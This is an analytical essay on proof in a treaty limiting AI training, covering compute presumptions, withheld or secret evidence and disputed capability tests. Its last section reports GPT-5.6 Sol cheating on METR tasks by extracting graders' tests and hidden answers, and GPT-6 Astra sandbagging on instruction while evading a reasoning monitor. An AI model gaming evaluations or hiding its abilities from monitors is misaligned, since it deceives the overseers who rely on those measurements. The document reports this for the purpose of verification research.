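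Many legal systems presume that a person is dead after seven years without news. Anyone who claims the person is alive must then provide evidence, and a recent letter would be enough. A treaty on AI training would likewise have to specify which fact triggers the presumption, what the tribunal then presumes, who must rebut it, and how strong the rebutting evidence must be.

The strength of the answer a presumption requires matters most. Under a light presumption, A only has to produce some evidence, and B must then prove its case as usual. Under a heavy one, A has to persuade the tribunal that the presumed fact is false, so A loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. A few presumptions allow no answer. English law "conclusively" presumes that a child under ten cannot be guilty of an offence, which is another way of exempting young children.

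### The European presumption at 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities on a level with those of the most advanced models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue with the notification that its model is an exception.

The European Commission places the burden of evidence on the developer, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission expects test results, or forecasts if training is unfinished, and strongly advises adding details such as the model's design, size and training data. It also considers the amount of computation at this stage, so a developer at 10^26 FLOP would find it harder to rebut the presumption than one at 1.1 × 10^25. Safety measures cannot rebut it because,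 in the Commission's view, the model still poses the risks they are meant to reduce.

Before the Commission rejects a developer's arguments, it sends the developer a draft decision and lets the developer see the file and respond. The developer's duties continue in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

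The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until August 2026, so the courts have had little time to explain what "manifestly" requires. The EU's Digital Markets Act uses almost the same words for its presumption that very large online platforms are "gatekeepers". A company can meet this standard, though not easily. In 2023 the Commission accepted rebuttals for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser, but it rejected one from ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and the EU's General Court upheld that decision in 2024.

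The European presumption is fair mainly because the developer has the model and can test it, and because wrongly rejecting a rebuttal only creates extra work. A treaty's presumption would more often concern past events, and a mistake would do far more harm.

### "Shall be assumed"

The MIRI draft presumes that unauthorised training above its limits aims at superintelligence. This spares B from proving A's purpose, but B must first prove that A used more computation than the limits allow, which is the hardest part of its case.

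The assumption is probably conclusive. "Shall be assumed" appears among the definitions, and the text gives A no way to rebut it. By contrast, Scher and colleagues write elsewhere of a "presumption of approval" for chip sales between members and a "presumption of denial" for sales to outsiders, which both leave room for exceptions. Article XI gives an accused state five days to clarify its conduct, but this is mainly a chance to dispute the excess. Nothing in the article suggests that an innocent purpose would be a defence.

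A can at least argue that the clause is narrow. It covers breaches of the "limits described in Article IV", and a state that fails to report a small run has not necessarily exceeded a limit. Article XIII supports this reading because it refers to "declared training" that is also "within the limits of Article IV", as if these were separate conditions.

A conclusive assumption saves the tribunal from investigating motives, but it could also lead to the use of force under Article XII. Suppose A's total came to 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP only because the tribunal added two later rounds that A had openly declared. The tribunal would then have to assume that A had been trying to build a machine capable of destroying humanity. A's main protection would be the requirement that any forcible response be "necessary and proportionate".

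*Salabiaku v. France* (1988), a European Court of Human Rights case, concerned a man who had collected a trunk containing cannabis at a Paris airport. French customs law presumed from his possession of the trunk that he was a smuggler. The court allowed such presumptions if states keep them within reasonable limits, taking account of what is at stake and of the right to a defence. That was a criminal case against an individual, but the test is sensible for treaties too. The MIRI clause fails it, because the stakes are as high as they could be and there is no defence. A should be able to show that the excess was small, or that it had declared every round. If it did, it would still have broken the ceiling, but other states could not treat the breach as an attempt to build superintelligence.

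### Four possible triggers

If a developer declares computation near the limit, such as 90 per cent of the ceiling, the tribunal has good reason only to require a speed test, not to presume a violation. An honest developer that wants the best lawful model will also train close to the ceiling. Presuming a breach above 8 × 10^23 FLOP, for instance, would in effect lower the ceiling to that number.

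*Unexplained chip-hours.* A needed another 10^23 FLOP to pass the ceiling, which takes about 70,000 chip-hours at 40 per cent utilisation, or 7 per cent of what its cluster provided over the 20 days. If A could not account for 70,000 hours, B would ask the tribunal to presume that the chips were running, that they were training, and that they were training this model. A power record might support the first presumption. The third would need evidence about the model itself, such as parameters that changed more than training on the declared text can explain.

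*Missing chips.* Article V of the MIRI draft requires states to update their chip registers at least every 90 days, which is long enough for about 325 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation to perform 10^24 operations. If that many chips disappeared from A's register, B would not need the tribunal to presume that A had used them for training. Article V also requires the Technical Body's approval for every transfer, so the tribunal would only have to presume that A had moved the chips. The draft also treats broken chips as working until the Technical Body has certified their destruction. This presumption is fair because an owner can easily keep a broken chip until inspectors arrive.

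*Monitoring gaps.* How much computation the chips could have done during a gap matters more than how long it lasted. At its maximum 16-bit rate, A's cluster would need almost 14 hours to perform the 10^23 operations between its declared total and the ceiling. With 8-bit arithmetic, seven hours would be enough. A treaty could apply this calculation to every cluster and exempt gaps too short for the cluster to have reached the ceiling. It should also require the tribunal to determine who caused the gap, or B could disable A's monitors and then benefit from the presumption.

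### Six per cent of a large cluster

Unexplained computation is a much worse trigger for big operators. Suppose a state runs 20,000 H100-equivalents at 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days:

20,000 × 990 trillion operations a second × 0.4 × 7.776 million seconds ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Dean and Larsen hope to keep the error in their proposed audits of AI companies to about 6 per cent. In this case, that is 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly four times the treaty's ceiling. The auditors would have to get the error below about 1.6 per cent to rule out even one forbidden run, and to 0.016 per cent to rule out an unreported run of 10^22 FLOP. The 6 per cent is also a projection, and it concerns how chip-hours divide between kinds of work, which is easier to establish than the number of operations in a run.

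More frequent audits would not solve this. Six per cent of the same cluster's work over two weeks is about 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the ceiling, but a state could continue training the same model from one fortnight to the next.

Legitimate idle capacity is large enough to hide a violation. In one of Dean and Larsen's example disclosures, a company leaves 7 per cent of its computing capacity idle, including spare chips, broken-down chips and new racks not yet in use. On the 20,000-chip cluster, the same share could have produced 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP if secretly used for training. If the tribunal presumed a violation whenever that much computation was unexplained, it would presume one against almost every large operator every quarter.

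In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every plan to slow AI development needs such accounts, because without them a party could cheat by doing prohibited work on chips that nobody effectively monitors. He is probably right, but these accounts are too coarse to establish a breach of a ceiling as low as 10^24 FLOP.

The pattern of the missing hours is more informative than the total. Six per cent of the hours on 20,000 chips equals 1,200 chips working for the whole 90 days. If the unexplained time is a few minutes here and there as individual chips fail, nobody could have used much of it for a large run, because the chips in a run have to work together. If it falls on the same 1,200 linked chips for weeks, the state should have to explain what they were doing.

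### When half the alarms are false

A monitor's alarm may be no better a reason to presume a violation than a gap in the accounts, because many alarms can be false even if the monitor is usually right. Suppose that 2 per cent of monitored periods contain a violation, and that the monitor flags 90 per cent of those periods and 2 per cent of the lawful ones. Out of 10,000 periods, it would flag 180 with a violation and 196 without one.

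| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Lawful | 196 | 9,604 | 9,800 |
| Total | 376 | 9,624 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 376 flagged periods contain a violation, or about 48 per cent. If the tribunal decided on the balance of probabilities, B would narrowly lose on this evidence alone, although the monitor is right about 98 per cent of the time.

In a real dispute, nobody would know how common violations are. With these error rates, a flagged period is more likely than not to contain a violation only if more than about 2.2 per cent of all periods contain one. For a flag to make the tribunal 95 per cent sure, the tribunal would need to have thought there was a 30 per cent chance of a violation before seeing the flag. Good evidence from a whistle-blower could justify that estimate, but B's suspicion could not if it arose only from the flag.

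A presumption based on a single flag would eventually apply to most honest states too. If each period lasts a day and the errors are independent, a state that never breaks the rules has an 84 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 90 days.

If a second monitor with the same error rates flags the same period, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's, the chance of a violation rises from 48 to about 98 per cent. One flag should therefore create only a weak presumption, which A could rebut with any credible explanation, while two independent flags could justify a strong one.

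### "Not able to verify"

Under nuclear safeguards, a state can be reported because inspectors could not verify its compliance, without a presumption that it is guilty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. According to UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, the agency has to verify that a state's declarations are both correct and complete. Paragraph 19 of the standard agreement lets the agency's Board of Governors report a state to the UN Security Council if the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", even without proof that the state diverted anything.

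Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, explains that the negotiators wanted the Board to be able to act without a definitive finding because they knew that inspectors would rarely be able to prove diversion. But he warns that the Board cannot conclude that diversion occurred just because a purpose is unknown. That conclusion requires enough evidence to make diversion more likely than not, and the agency must seriously investigate any reasonable explanation. Paragraph 19 also requires the Board to give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

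On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board declared Iran in breach of its obligations for the first time in almost 20 years, according to Reuters' *IAEA board declares Iran in breach of non-proliferation duties, diplomats say* (2025). In the resolution, quoted in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material amounted to non-compliance. It separately found that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion, which concerned the limits of what the agency knew rather than Iran's conduct.

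Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States followed nine days later, and the agency withdrew its inspectors. The IAEA estimates that just before the attacks Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, not far below weapons grade. A year later it could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. Iran had passed a law suspending cooperation, and argued that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections impracticable. Both Iran's refusals and the bombing therefore contributed to the agency's inability to verify.

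An inability to verify compliance can also have an innocent cause. The IAEA no longer draws conclusions about some states with little or no nuclear material, because their old agreements suspend both their duty to make an initial report and the agency's right to carry out checks. Any body that finds it cannot verify compliance in AI training should have to explain why.

Article VII of the MIRI draft has a rule of this kind. If the Technical Body cannot get enough assurance that hardware is not in prohibited use, the state must switch it off, even if no one has found a violation, and inspectors or other approved means must confirm that it stays off. Twenty days without power would deprive A of as much computation as the disputed run used. That is a large loss for a state that did nothing wrong, but the chips can be switched on again. The measures in Article XI, such as sanctions, require the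 Council to determine that a violation occurred, and it is sensible to require more proof for them than for a temporary shutdown.

### Proving that nothing happened

The best argument for presumptions is that the accused holds the evidence. A can easily measure its own utilisation, but B needs A's help to do so. The International Court of Justice recognised a similar problem in a 2010 case about Ahmadou Diallo, a Guinean businessman whom the Democratic Republic of the Congo had detained and expelled. Guinea complained that he had not received the procedural protections he was due. The court would not generally require Guinea to prove this negative, because a government can usually produce documents showing that it followed proper procedure.

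That reasoning helps B when A could prove something positive, such as how long each step took or where a chip is. It counts against B if A would have to prove that no secret run took place anywhere, since records from declared data centres cannot rule out a hidden one.

Iraq shows how presuming a violation from missing records can go wrong. In 1991 the Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons under international supervision. Iraq secretly destroyed many of them that summer and kept few records. In February 2003 Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, reported that an Iraqi document suggested about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. He warned that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist". The American and British governments, which invaded the next month, were convinced that Iraq still had such weapons. The US-led Iraq Survey Group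 later found no stockpiles.

Iraq had broken its duty to destroy the weapons under supervision, and the missing records justified tougher inspections but did not prove that the weapons still existed. The MIRI draft similarly forbids states to destroy chips without oversight. A state that did so would be in breach, but a tribunal should not presume from this that the state had used the chips to train a forbidden model.

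A treaty should let a tribunal presume a violation only in cases involving known training runs or registered chips. If the accused state can account for every chip on its register, the accuser should have to produce some evidence of a hidden site before the accused state has to respond.

In the worked case, the most useful presumption would be about utilisation. Once B had proved the number of chips and the length of the run, the tribunal could presume a high but achievable rate of 55 per cent unless A proved a lower one. A's presumed total would then be 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The default should be high because A can use its own records to prove a lower rate, while B has no comparable way to prove a higher one. A high default also removes the advantage a developer would gain from being secretly more efficient than outsiders expect. A could rebut the presumption with a speed test, proof that the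 run used the tested code, and the recorded step times. If A did not, the tribunal could order the cluster switched off until A provided this evidence, but a presumed utilisation rate alone should never justify an attack.

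## What if the decisive evidence is secret or withheld?

State B says 2,048 chips ran for 20 days, and a tribunal will ask how it knows. B's source could be a satellite, a power meter it has hacked, or an engineer on State A's staff who reports to B's intelligence service. A will replace the meter if B reveals it, and will arrest the engineer if B reveals something only the engineer could have known.

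A has secrets too. Its model's 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up about 200 gigabytes and fit on a pocket drive. Anyone who copies them has the whole product of the run. The training code and the choice of data would help a competitor build the next model.

A may also need to reveal military work to defend itself. At 40 per cent utilisation, the declared run leaves about 352,000 chip-hours unexplained. A might have spent them on breaking codes, which would fully answer the charge of extra training, but A would have to describe the codebreaking to prove it. Even by disclosing the step times that support its figure of 26 per cent utilisation, A would reveal to B's generals that its cluster is slow.

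### What may leave the data centre

Under Article IV of the MIRI draft, staff of the Coalition Technical Body may examine A's code and data at the training site, under supervision and with safeguards against copying. Inspectors may not remove storage devices or data. If A doesn't give them enough access, the Technical Body can refuse permission for the run. This is a good rule because A faces the consequences of its secrecy before training starts, and nobody has to guess what it is hiding.

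Checkpoints are different, because A must hand them over to the Technical Body on request, including the final model. Under Article X, the United States and China receive everything the Technical Body receives, which, read literally, includes A's parameters. But under Article XIII, states will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Scher and colleagues probably meant Article XIII to prevail, but a third country would want that precedence in writing.

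After a challenge inspection, the inspectors may give the Executive Council only information relevant to the agreement. This protects A's secrets, but it could hurt A's defence. An inspector might report the speed of the chips and leave out a network fault that explained it.

The draft gives a tribunal in The Hague no right to any of this material. The Council must supply "appropriate information" in a dispute and may arrange closed technical sessions, but those rules are for disputes that the Council itself is handling. An outside tribunal might have only the inspectors' reports and testimony, the access logs, and any hashes A had deposited. If B were the United States or China, it would have the Technical Body's whole file and would know more than the judges. The treaty should give the tribunal the same file and let its experts examine the rest on site.

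### The orders that Britain withheld

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The International Court of Justice (1949) had to decide whether Albania was responsible for the explosions and whether Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty.

Albania argued that the warships had come to intimidate it and to spy on its coastal defences. One captain's report described those defences "with reference to XCU", which was evidently a set of naval orders. The court asked for the orders, but Britain pleaded naval secrecy and its witnesses refused to discuss them. The court decided that it could not draw from the refusal any conclusion that differed from what the events showed. The ships had sailed in line, with their guns in the normal position, and had not opened fire even after the explosions. The judges held by 14 votes to 2 that the passage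 was lawful.

The court could decide the case without the orders because witnesses had seen what the ships did. Nobody outside A's data centre saw how fast its chips ran, so a withheld training log would leave a much larger gap in the evidence.

Albania held most of the evidence about the mines. The court refused to presume that a state knows everything that happens in its waters, or to shift the burden of proof. But it recognised that a victim state often cannot get direct proof from inside another state's territory. It therefore allowed the victim "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", as long as the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt.

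The evidence against Albania met that test. Albania had watched the channel so closely that it fired towards British cruisers. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and the court's experts estimated that laying the minefield took at least two hours. Albania had also protested fiercely about British ships while saying nothing about the mines. The court voted 11 to 5 to hold Albania responsible because it must have known of the mines, although the judges never found out who laid them.

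B would cite this passage because A controls its own data centre. But B's circumstantial evidence has to lead to a single conclusion, and 20 days of busy chips are consistent with both 26 and 40 per cent. B's argument would also be weaker if A had admitted inspectors throughout, because A would not then have had exclusive control.

Britain defended its unauthorised sweep by arguing that it had to secure the mines before somebody removed them. The court rejected this defence, partly because only the most powerful states could use such a right. But the court still treated the mines as evidence, and Britain's only penalty was a declaration that it had broken the law. B might decide to hack A's cluster for evidence if it expected no penalty beyond a similar declaration.

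Stolen logs would be less convincing than the mines, however, because a hacker can edit a log unobserved. Faking 22 moored mines is hard, and a French naval officer watched the sweep. If A had deposited hashes of its logs during the run, the tribunal could check the stolen copy against them without having to trust B.

### The blacked-out minutes

Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide during the 1992–1995 war. It wanted the full records of the Supreme Defence Council, the body in charge of the Yugoslav army, to show how closely Belgrade had directed the Bosnian Serb forces. Bosnia had copies with passages blacked out, and Serbia said the missing text was a military secret.

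The International Court of Justice (2007) twice declined to order full copies. Bosnia then argued that Serbia should have to disprove its responsibility for the killings. The court did not agree, and pointed out that Bosnia already had extensive evidence, especially from the UN criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It added that it had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion that it might draw its own conclusions, but it did not say whether it had drawn any. Bosnia's lawyer Sakib Softic gave a similar account of the court's reasons in IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?*

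The International Court of Justice held Serbia responsible for breaching the Genocide Convention but not for committing genocide (ASIL, *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention*). Its vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented. He thought the court should have demanded the unedited records or, failing that, allowed Bosnia to rely more freely on inference.

He was right about the order. Under Article 49 of its Statute, the court takes formal note of any refusal to produce documents, but Serbia never had to refuse an order because the court never made one. There was also some reason to doubt Serbia's motive. Lawyers quoted in memoria.cat's *Srebrenica, la vergonya d'Europa* said that Belgrade had openly asked the criminal tribunal for the cuts to protect its case in The Hague. This account is second-hand, but the court could have tested it if it had ordered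 production.

Bosnia also faced a very high standard of proof, because the court requires "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity. The MIRI draft could create the same difficulty for B, because it assumes that unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. A could argue that a charge this grave needs the same proof as genocide, and B might then lose a case it would have won by alleging only that A exceeded the computation limits.

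### A refusal at the World Trade Organization

In 1999 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body considered the consequences of refusing to provide evidence more directly, in Canada–Aircraft. Brazil had complained that Canada subsidised exports of its regional jets. The panel that first heard the case asked Canada for details of a state lender's financing of a sale to an American airline. Canada refused, citing confidentiality, although the panel had adopted special procedures to protect business secrets. The panel drew no inference from the refusal and found that Brazil had not proved a subsidy.

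The Appellate Body held that Canada had been legally bound to answer. The panel could have drawn an adverse inference, meaning a conclusion against a party because it withheld evidence under its control. The refusal was one of the facts from which the panel could reason, so drawing the inference would not have been a punishment. The Appellate Body said it might well have drawn the inference itself, but it deferred to the panel's discretion, so Canada still won the point.

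Britain, Serbia and Canada all withheld documents, and none of them lost on the disputed issue because of it. A state in A's position would know this, so the treaty should specify when the tribunal is to draw an adverse inference instead of leaving it to the judges' discretion.

### What follows if State A refuses

Suppose the tribunal orders A to produce the time of every training step and offers to examine the records at A's site, but A refuses. If A controls the records and almost certainly kept them, the tribunal can fairly infer that they don't support a rate of 26 per cent. But they might show 27 per cent, which is still below the limit. B would have to prove the number of chips and the length of the run, and offer some evidence of a rate above 28.5 per cent, such as an earlier speed test. The tribunal could rule without evidence of the rate only if the treaty set a presumed rate.

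Some refusals should not count against A. Article VII of the draft allows less physical access at sites sensitive for national security. If the Technical Body had agreed to such an arrangement, A could rely on it.

B may also be withholding evidence. If its satellite recorded little activity at the cluster for six days, B would not want to mention it. The tribunal should order B to produce its readings for all 20 days and draw an inference against B if it produces only those that support its case.

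### Intelligence that the accused cannot see

Intelligence services normally share secrets on condition that the recipient does not pass them on without permission. Scher and colleagues suggest this rule, known as originator control, as a possible model for the treaty's reports. They note that the IAEA has used intelligence from its members in its work on Iran and North Korea.

At a closed meeting in February 1993, the IAEA's board looked at American satellite photographs of a suspected nuclear waste site in North Korea. It then demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused, but the photographs had given the board good grounds for asking. In 2008 the agency reported that it was not authorised to give Iran copies of much of the material about the country's alleged weapons work. Iran called the documents forgeries and could not examine them properly.

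Intelligence is therefore more useful as a reason to inspect than as proof of a violation, because an inspection produces evidence that both states can see. The MIRI draft requires A to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council approving a challenge inspection, so a tip-off in the first week of a 20-day run could still lead to a direct measurement.

### Four ways to examine a secret

The International Court of Justice can hold a hearing behind closed doors, but the opposing state still attends, so this keeps secrets only from the public. Some national courts consider evidence that the accused never sees, while a security-cleared lawyer argues on the accused's behalf. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2009 that detained terrorism suspects must still learn enough about the allegations to answer them. A might therefore need to be told that each step took 3.0 seconds, which could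 be enough to expose B's sensor. If A lost without being told this, it could object that it had no chance to explain the reading.

Court-appointed experts can inspect secret evidence where it is kept. In the Corfu Channel case, the court sent two naval officers to the Yugoslav port of Šibenik to check a witness's claim that he had seen mines loaded there. In a training case, the experts could read A's code and time its steps inside the data centre, then take away only a report that A had checked for secrets. If B lost, it could claim that A had prepared the machines for the visit or cut too much from the report. If A lost, it could challenge the experts' assumptions, as Judge Zoričić did in 1949 when he objected that the court's experts had assumed normal weather and lookouts although nobody knew the date the mines were laid.

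The checks could run in a jointly trusted computing facility, like the separate data centre that Harack and colleagues propose, instead of on A's machines. A would bring its files, an agreed program would check them, and only the result would leave the facility.

The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a similar idea for nuclear weapons between 1996 and 2002. Their detector measured the plutonium in a closed container but showed inspectors only a red or a green light. They never put it into use. The owner has to be sure the device leaks nothing, and the inspectors have to be sure nobody has rigged it to show green, so each wants to be the last to handle it. The loser of a training case could likewise blame the hardware. B could also say A had brought the wrong files, unless the files' hashes matched those deposited during the run.

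A could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A would first publish a commitment, which, like a hash, fixes its code, data and parameters. A would then compute a short proof that this code, run on this data, produces these parameters in fewer than 10^24 operations. B could check the proof on an ordinary computer without trusting A's chips.

The computation is far too slow at present. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a model with 10 million parameters. A's model is 10,000 times larger and took 375,000 steps. A's failure to produce a proof would therefore not be evidence of a prohibited run, because nobody else could produce one either. Even if A did produce one, B could object that it covers only the training A chose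 to commit to.

### The price of more assurance

In an article for War on the Rocks in August 2026, Daley argues that better verification of AI can make agreement harder, because each additional assurance may expose something valuable. A series of signed reports from a data centre may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, even if each report contains only a total. Outage records may show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival can combine these reports with satellite images and hiring records, store everything, and analyse it again years later with better AI. If a state limits what it discloses, doubts remain, and opponents of the treaty at home can use them to demand more intrusive checks.

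Daley proposes a remedy called "filterability", which means keeping the answer about compliance technically separate from everything else and letting the inspected state check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Daley admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a hostile state.

The argument applies more strongly to continuous monitoring than to a single lawsuit. To settle the worked case, the tribunal needs to know only whether utilisation was above 28.5 per cent, and a yes or no reveals very little. Follow-up questions are riskier, because with seven yes-or-no questions, each using a different threshold, B could work out A's utilisation to within one percentage point. The tribunal should therefore fix its questions before the experts begin.

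A short list of questions will leave B with doubts, so the states have to agree beforehand on how much doubt they can accept. In 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a seismologist. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

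## How could a tribunal settle expert disagreement about what a model can do?

Suppose the treaty also bans models that can break into well-protected computer systems unaided. State B's experts test State A's model and report that it can do this, but A's own experts test it and report that it can't. The tribunal should not assume that one team is lying or incompetent, because in 2026 even one careful team could get several very different results from the same model.

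### How a capability test works

A capability test is a set of tasks with checkable results, such as repairing a program or finding a security flaw. Software called a harness gives the model a task, runs the commands the model writes, and returns the output for the model to use in its next step. This continues until the model submits an answer or uses up its allowance of tokens, time or money. A person, a program or another AI model then marks the answer. Models often succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers repeat the tasks.

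METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, uses such tasks to estimate a model's "time horizon". According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and calculates the length of task that the model completes half the time. The calculation fits a curve of this kind to the results:

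chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^s)

Task length is the time a person needs to complete the task, and s controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When the task length equals the time horizon, the chance of success is one half. A strong model completes nearly all the short tasks, so the estimate of its time horizon depends heavily on a few long ones.

Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability. It includes finding good prompts, supplying suitable tools and allowing enough attempts. Two teams that put different amounts of effort into it can get different scores for the same model without either making a mistake.

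### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The higher-scoring run cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000, so more spending does not explain its score. When ARC Prize set the model to a low level of reasoning effort, the gap in scores was wider, at 17.5 against 98.0 per cent.

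OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI stood to gain from the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra suggest that the effect is real.

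Both of Astra's scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare different companies' models under the same conditions, and the other harness to see what a model can do with its developer's own features. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is a mistake, and The Next Web acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did this when it set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside Sol's 7.8. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should have been compared with Astra's Standard score of 62.7.

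A tribunal applying a ban on an ability should use the higher score, because anyone misusing the model would choose software that works well. But a developer facing such a ban would not share OpenAI's interest in showing how to get more out of its model. A might recommend poor settings to lower the score inspectors get, so the tribunal cannot rely on A's advice about elicitation.

Test results also depend on how many tokens the model may use. In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how fast models were improving at cyber tasks when limited to 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In its cyber tests, AISI turns off the developers' safety filters and gives the model internet access to find out what a capable attacker could do. If A's experts tested the model with its filters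 on and B's tested it with them off, their reports could differ and both be accurate. Tests for a ban on producing such a model should have the filters off, because A can remove them at any time.

### Cheating and refusals

In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and found that the model often cheated. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts.

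| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. A tribunal could not choose between the rows by repeating the tasks, because the choice depends on which ability the treaty bans. A stolen answer is not evidence that a model can complete long software projects, but stealing it may be a small example of breaking into computers.

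Two cyber tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treat unexpected solutions in opposite ways. On ExploitBench, Astra failed to attack a program through the flaw it had been given, but it recalled a different flaw, broke in through that, and got full marks. On ExploitGym, an attack counts only if it uses the intended flaw. ExploitGym's rule makes sense for measuring a particular skill, but an attack that takes down a power company's network does the same harm whichever flaw it uses.

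The tribunal does not always have to choose a scoring rule. If the treaty's limit were a time horizon of 4 hours, Sol would exceed it on all three estimates, and both of METR's intervals start above 4 hours. If the limit were 100 hours, the outcome would depend on the scoring rule.

Refusals cause a similar problem. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal hides whether the model knew the answer. OpenAI gave Astra 60 questions on the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. OpenAI's warning threshold was 80 per cent. Astra scored 63 per cent if refusals and evasive answers counted as wrong, 90 per cent if they counted as right, and about 86 per cent if they were left out.

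Some apparent disagreements disappear when the experts score the test by the same rule. OpenAI and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, apparently both gave Astra the same set of virology questions. OpenAI reported a score of 63.1 per cent and SecureBio 57.8. But OpenAI counted refusals as correct, while SecureBio left them out. Under SecureBio's rule, OpenAI's figure falls to about 60.2 per cent. The remaining gap of 2.4 points could easily be due to chance in a test of 322 questions, or to SecureBio's use of an earlier version of the model.

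Testing a copy that the developer has trained not to refuse avoids most of this, but such a copy does not always score higher. On one protein test it scored 0.35, while the ordinary Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI reported the higher score, and a treaty should require the same.

### Leaked answers and hidden ability

A model can score too well because the answers were in its training data. Astra got 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which uses published flaws, but OpenAI suspected that some of those flaws had been in Astra's training data. It built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed after the training data ended, and Astra still did much better than Sol. Small details in a test can also give away information about the answers. On another test, early versions of Astra used a setting whose name included "single_true" to work out how many correct answers to look for.

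A model can also deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. A second AI model read the reasoning Astra wrote before each answer and looked for signs of deliberate failure. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, this monitor caught fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's deliberate wrong answers. It had caught nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

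Astra sandbagged on instruction, so the experiment is not evidence that it does so unprompted. But a state could give the same instruction, or train its model to do badly whenever a task looks like an inspection. Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and ran cleanly only during them. Researchers exposed this by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. Inspectors could likewise disguise their tests as everyday work, or search records of the model's real use for signs of the banned ability. The disguise would have to be good, because METR saw Sol reason about the test environment.

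Extra training can also uncover a hidden ability. In 2024, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples was often enough to bring the ability back without the password. However, Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be impossible to prove that testers have uncovered all of a sufficiently advanced AI's abilities.

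### Did GPT-6 Astra reach the Critical level?

In September 2026, OpenAI and Irregular, an outside security firm, published findings on the model Astra that seem to conflict. OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. Irregular, which tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI, found it much stronger than Sol but saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets".

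Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges on real software and devices, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and Sol 34, but neither solved any in Elite, the group Irregular predicted would be hardest. Irregular's predictions of difficulty were not always right, since Astra solved 39 per cent of the Hard challenges and only 30 per cent of the Medium ones.

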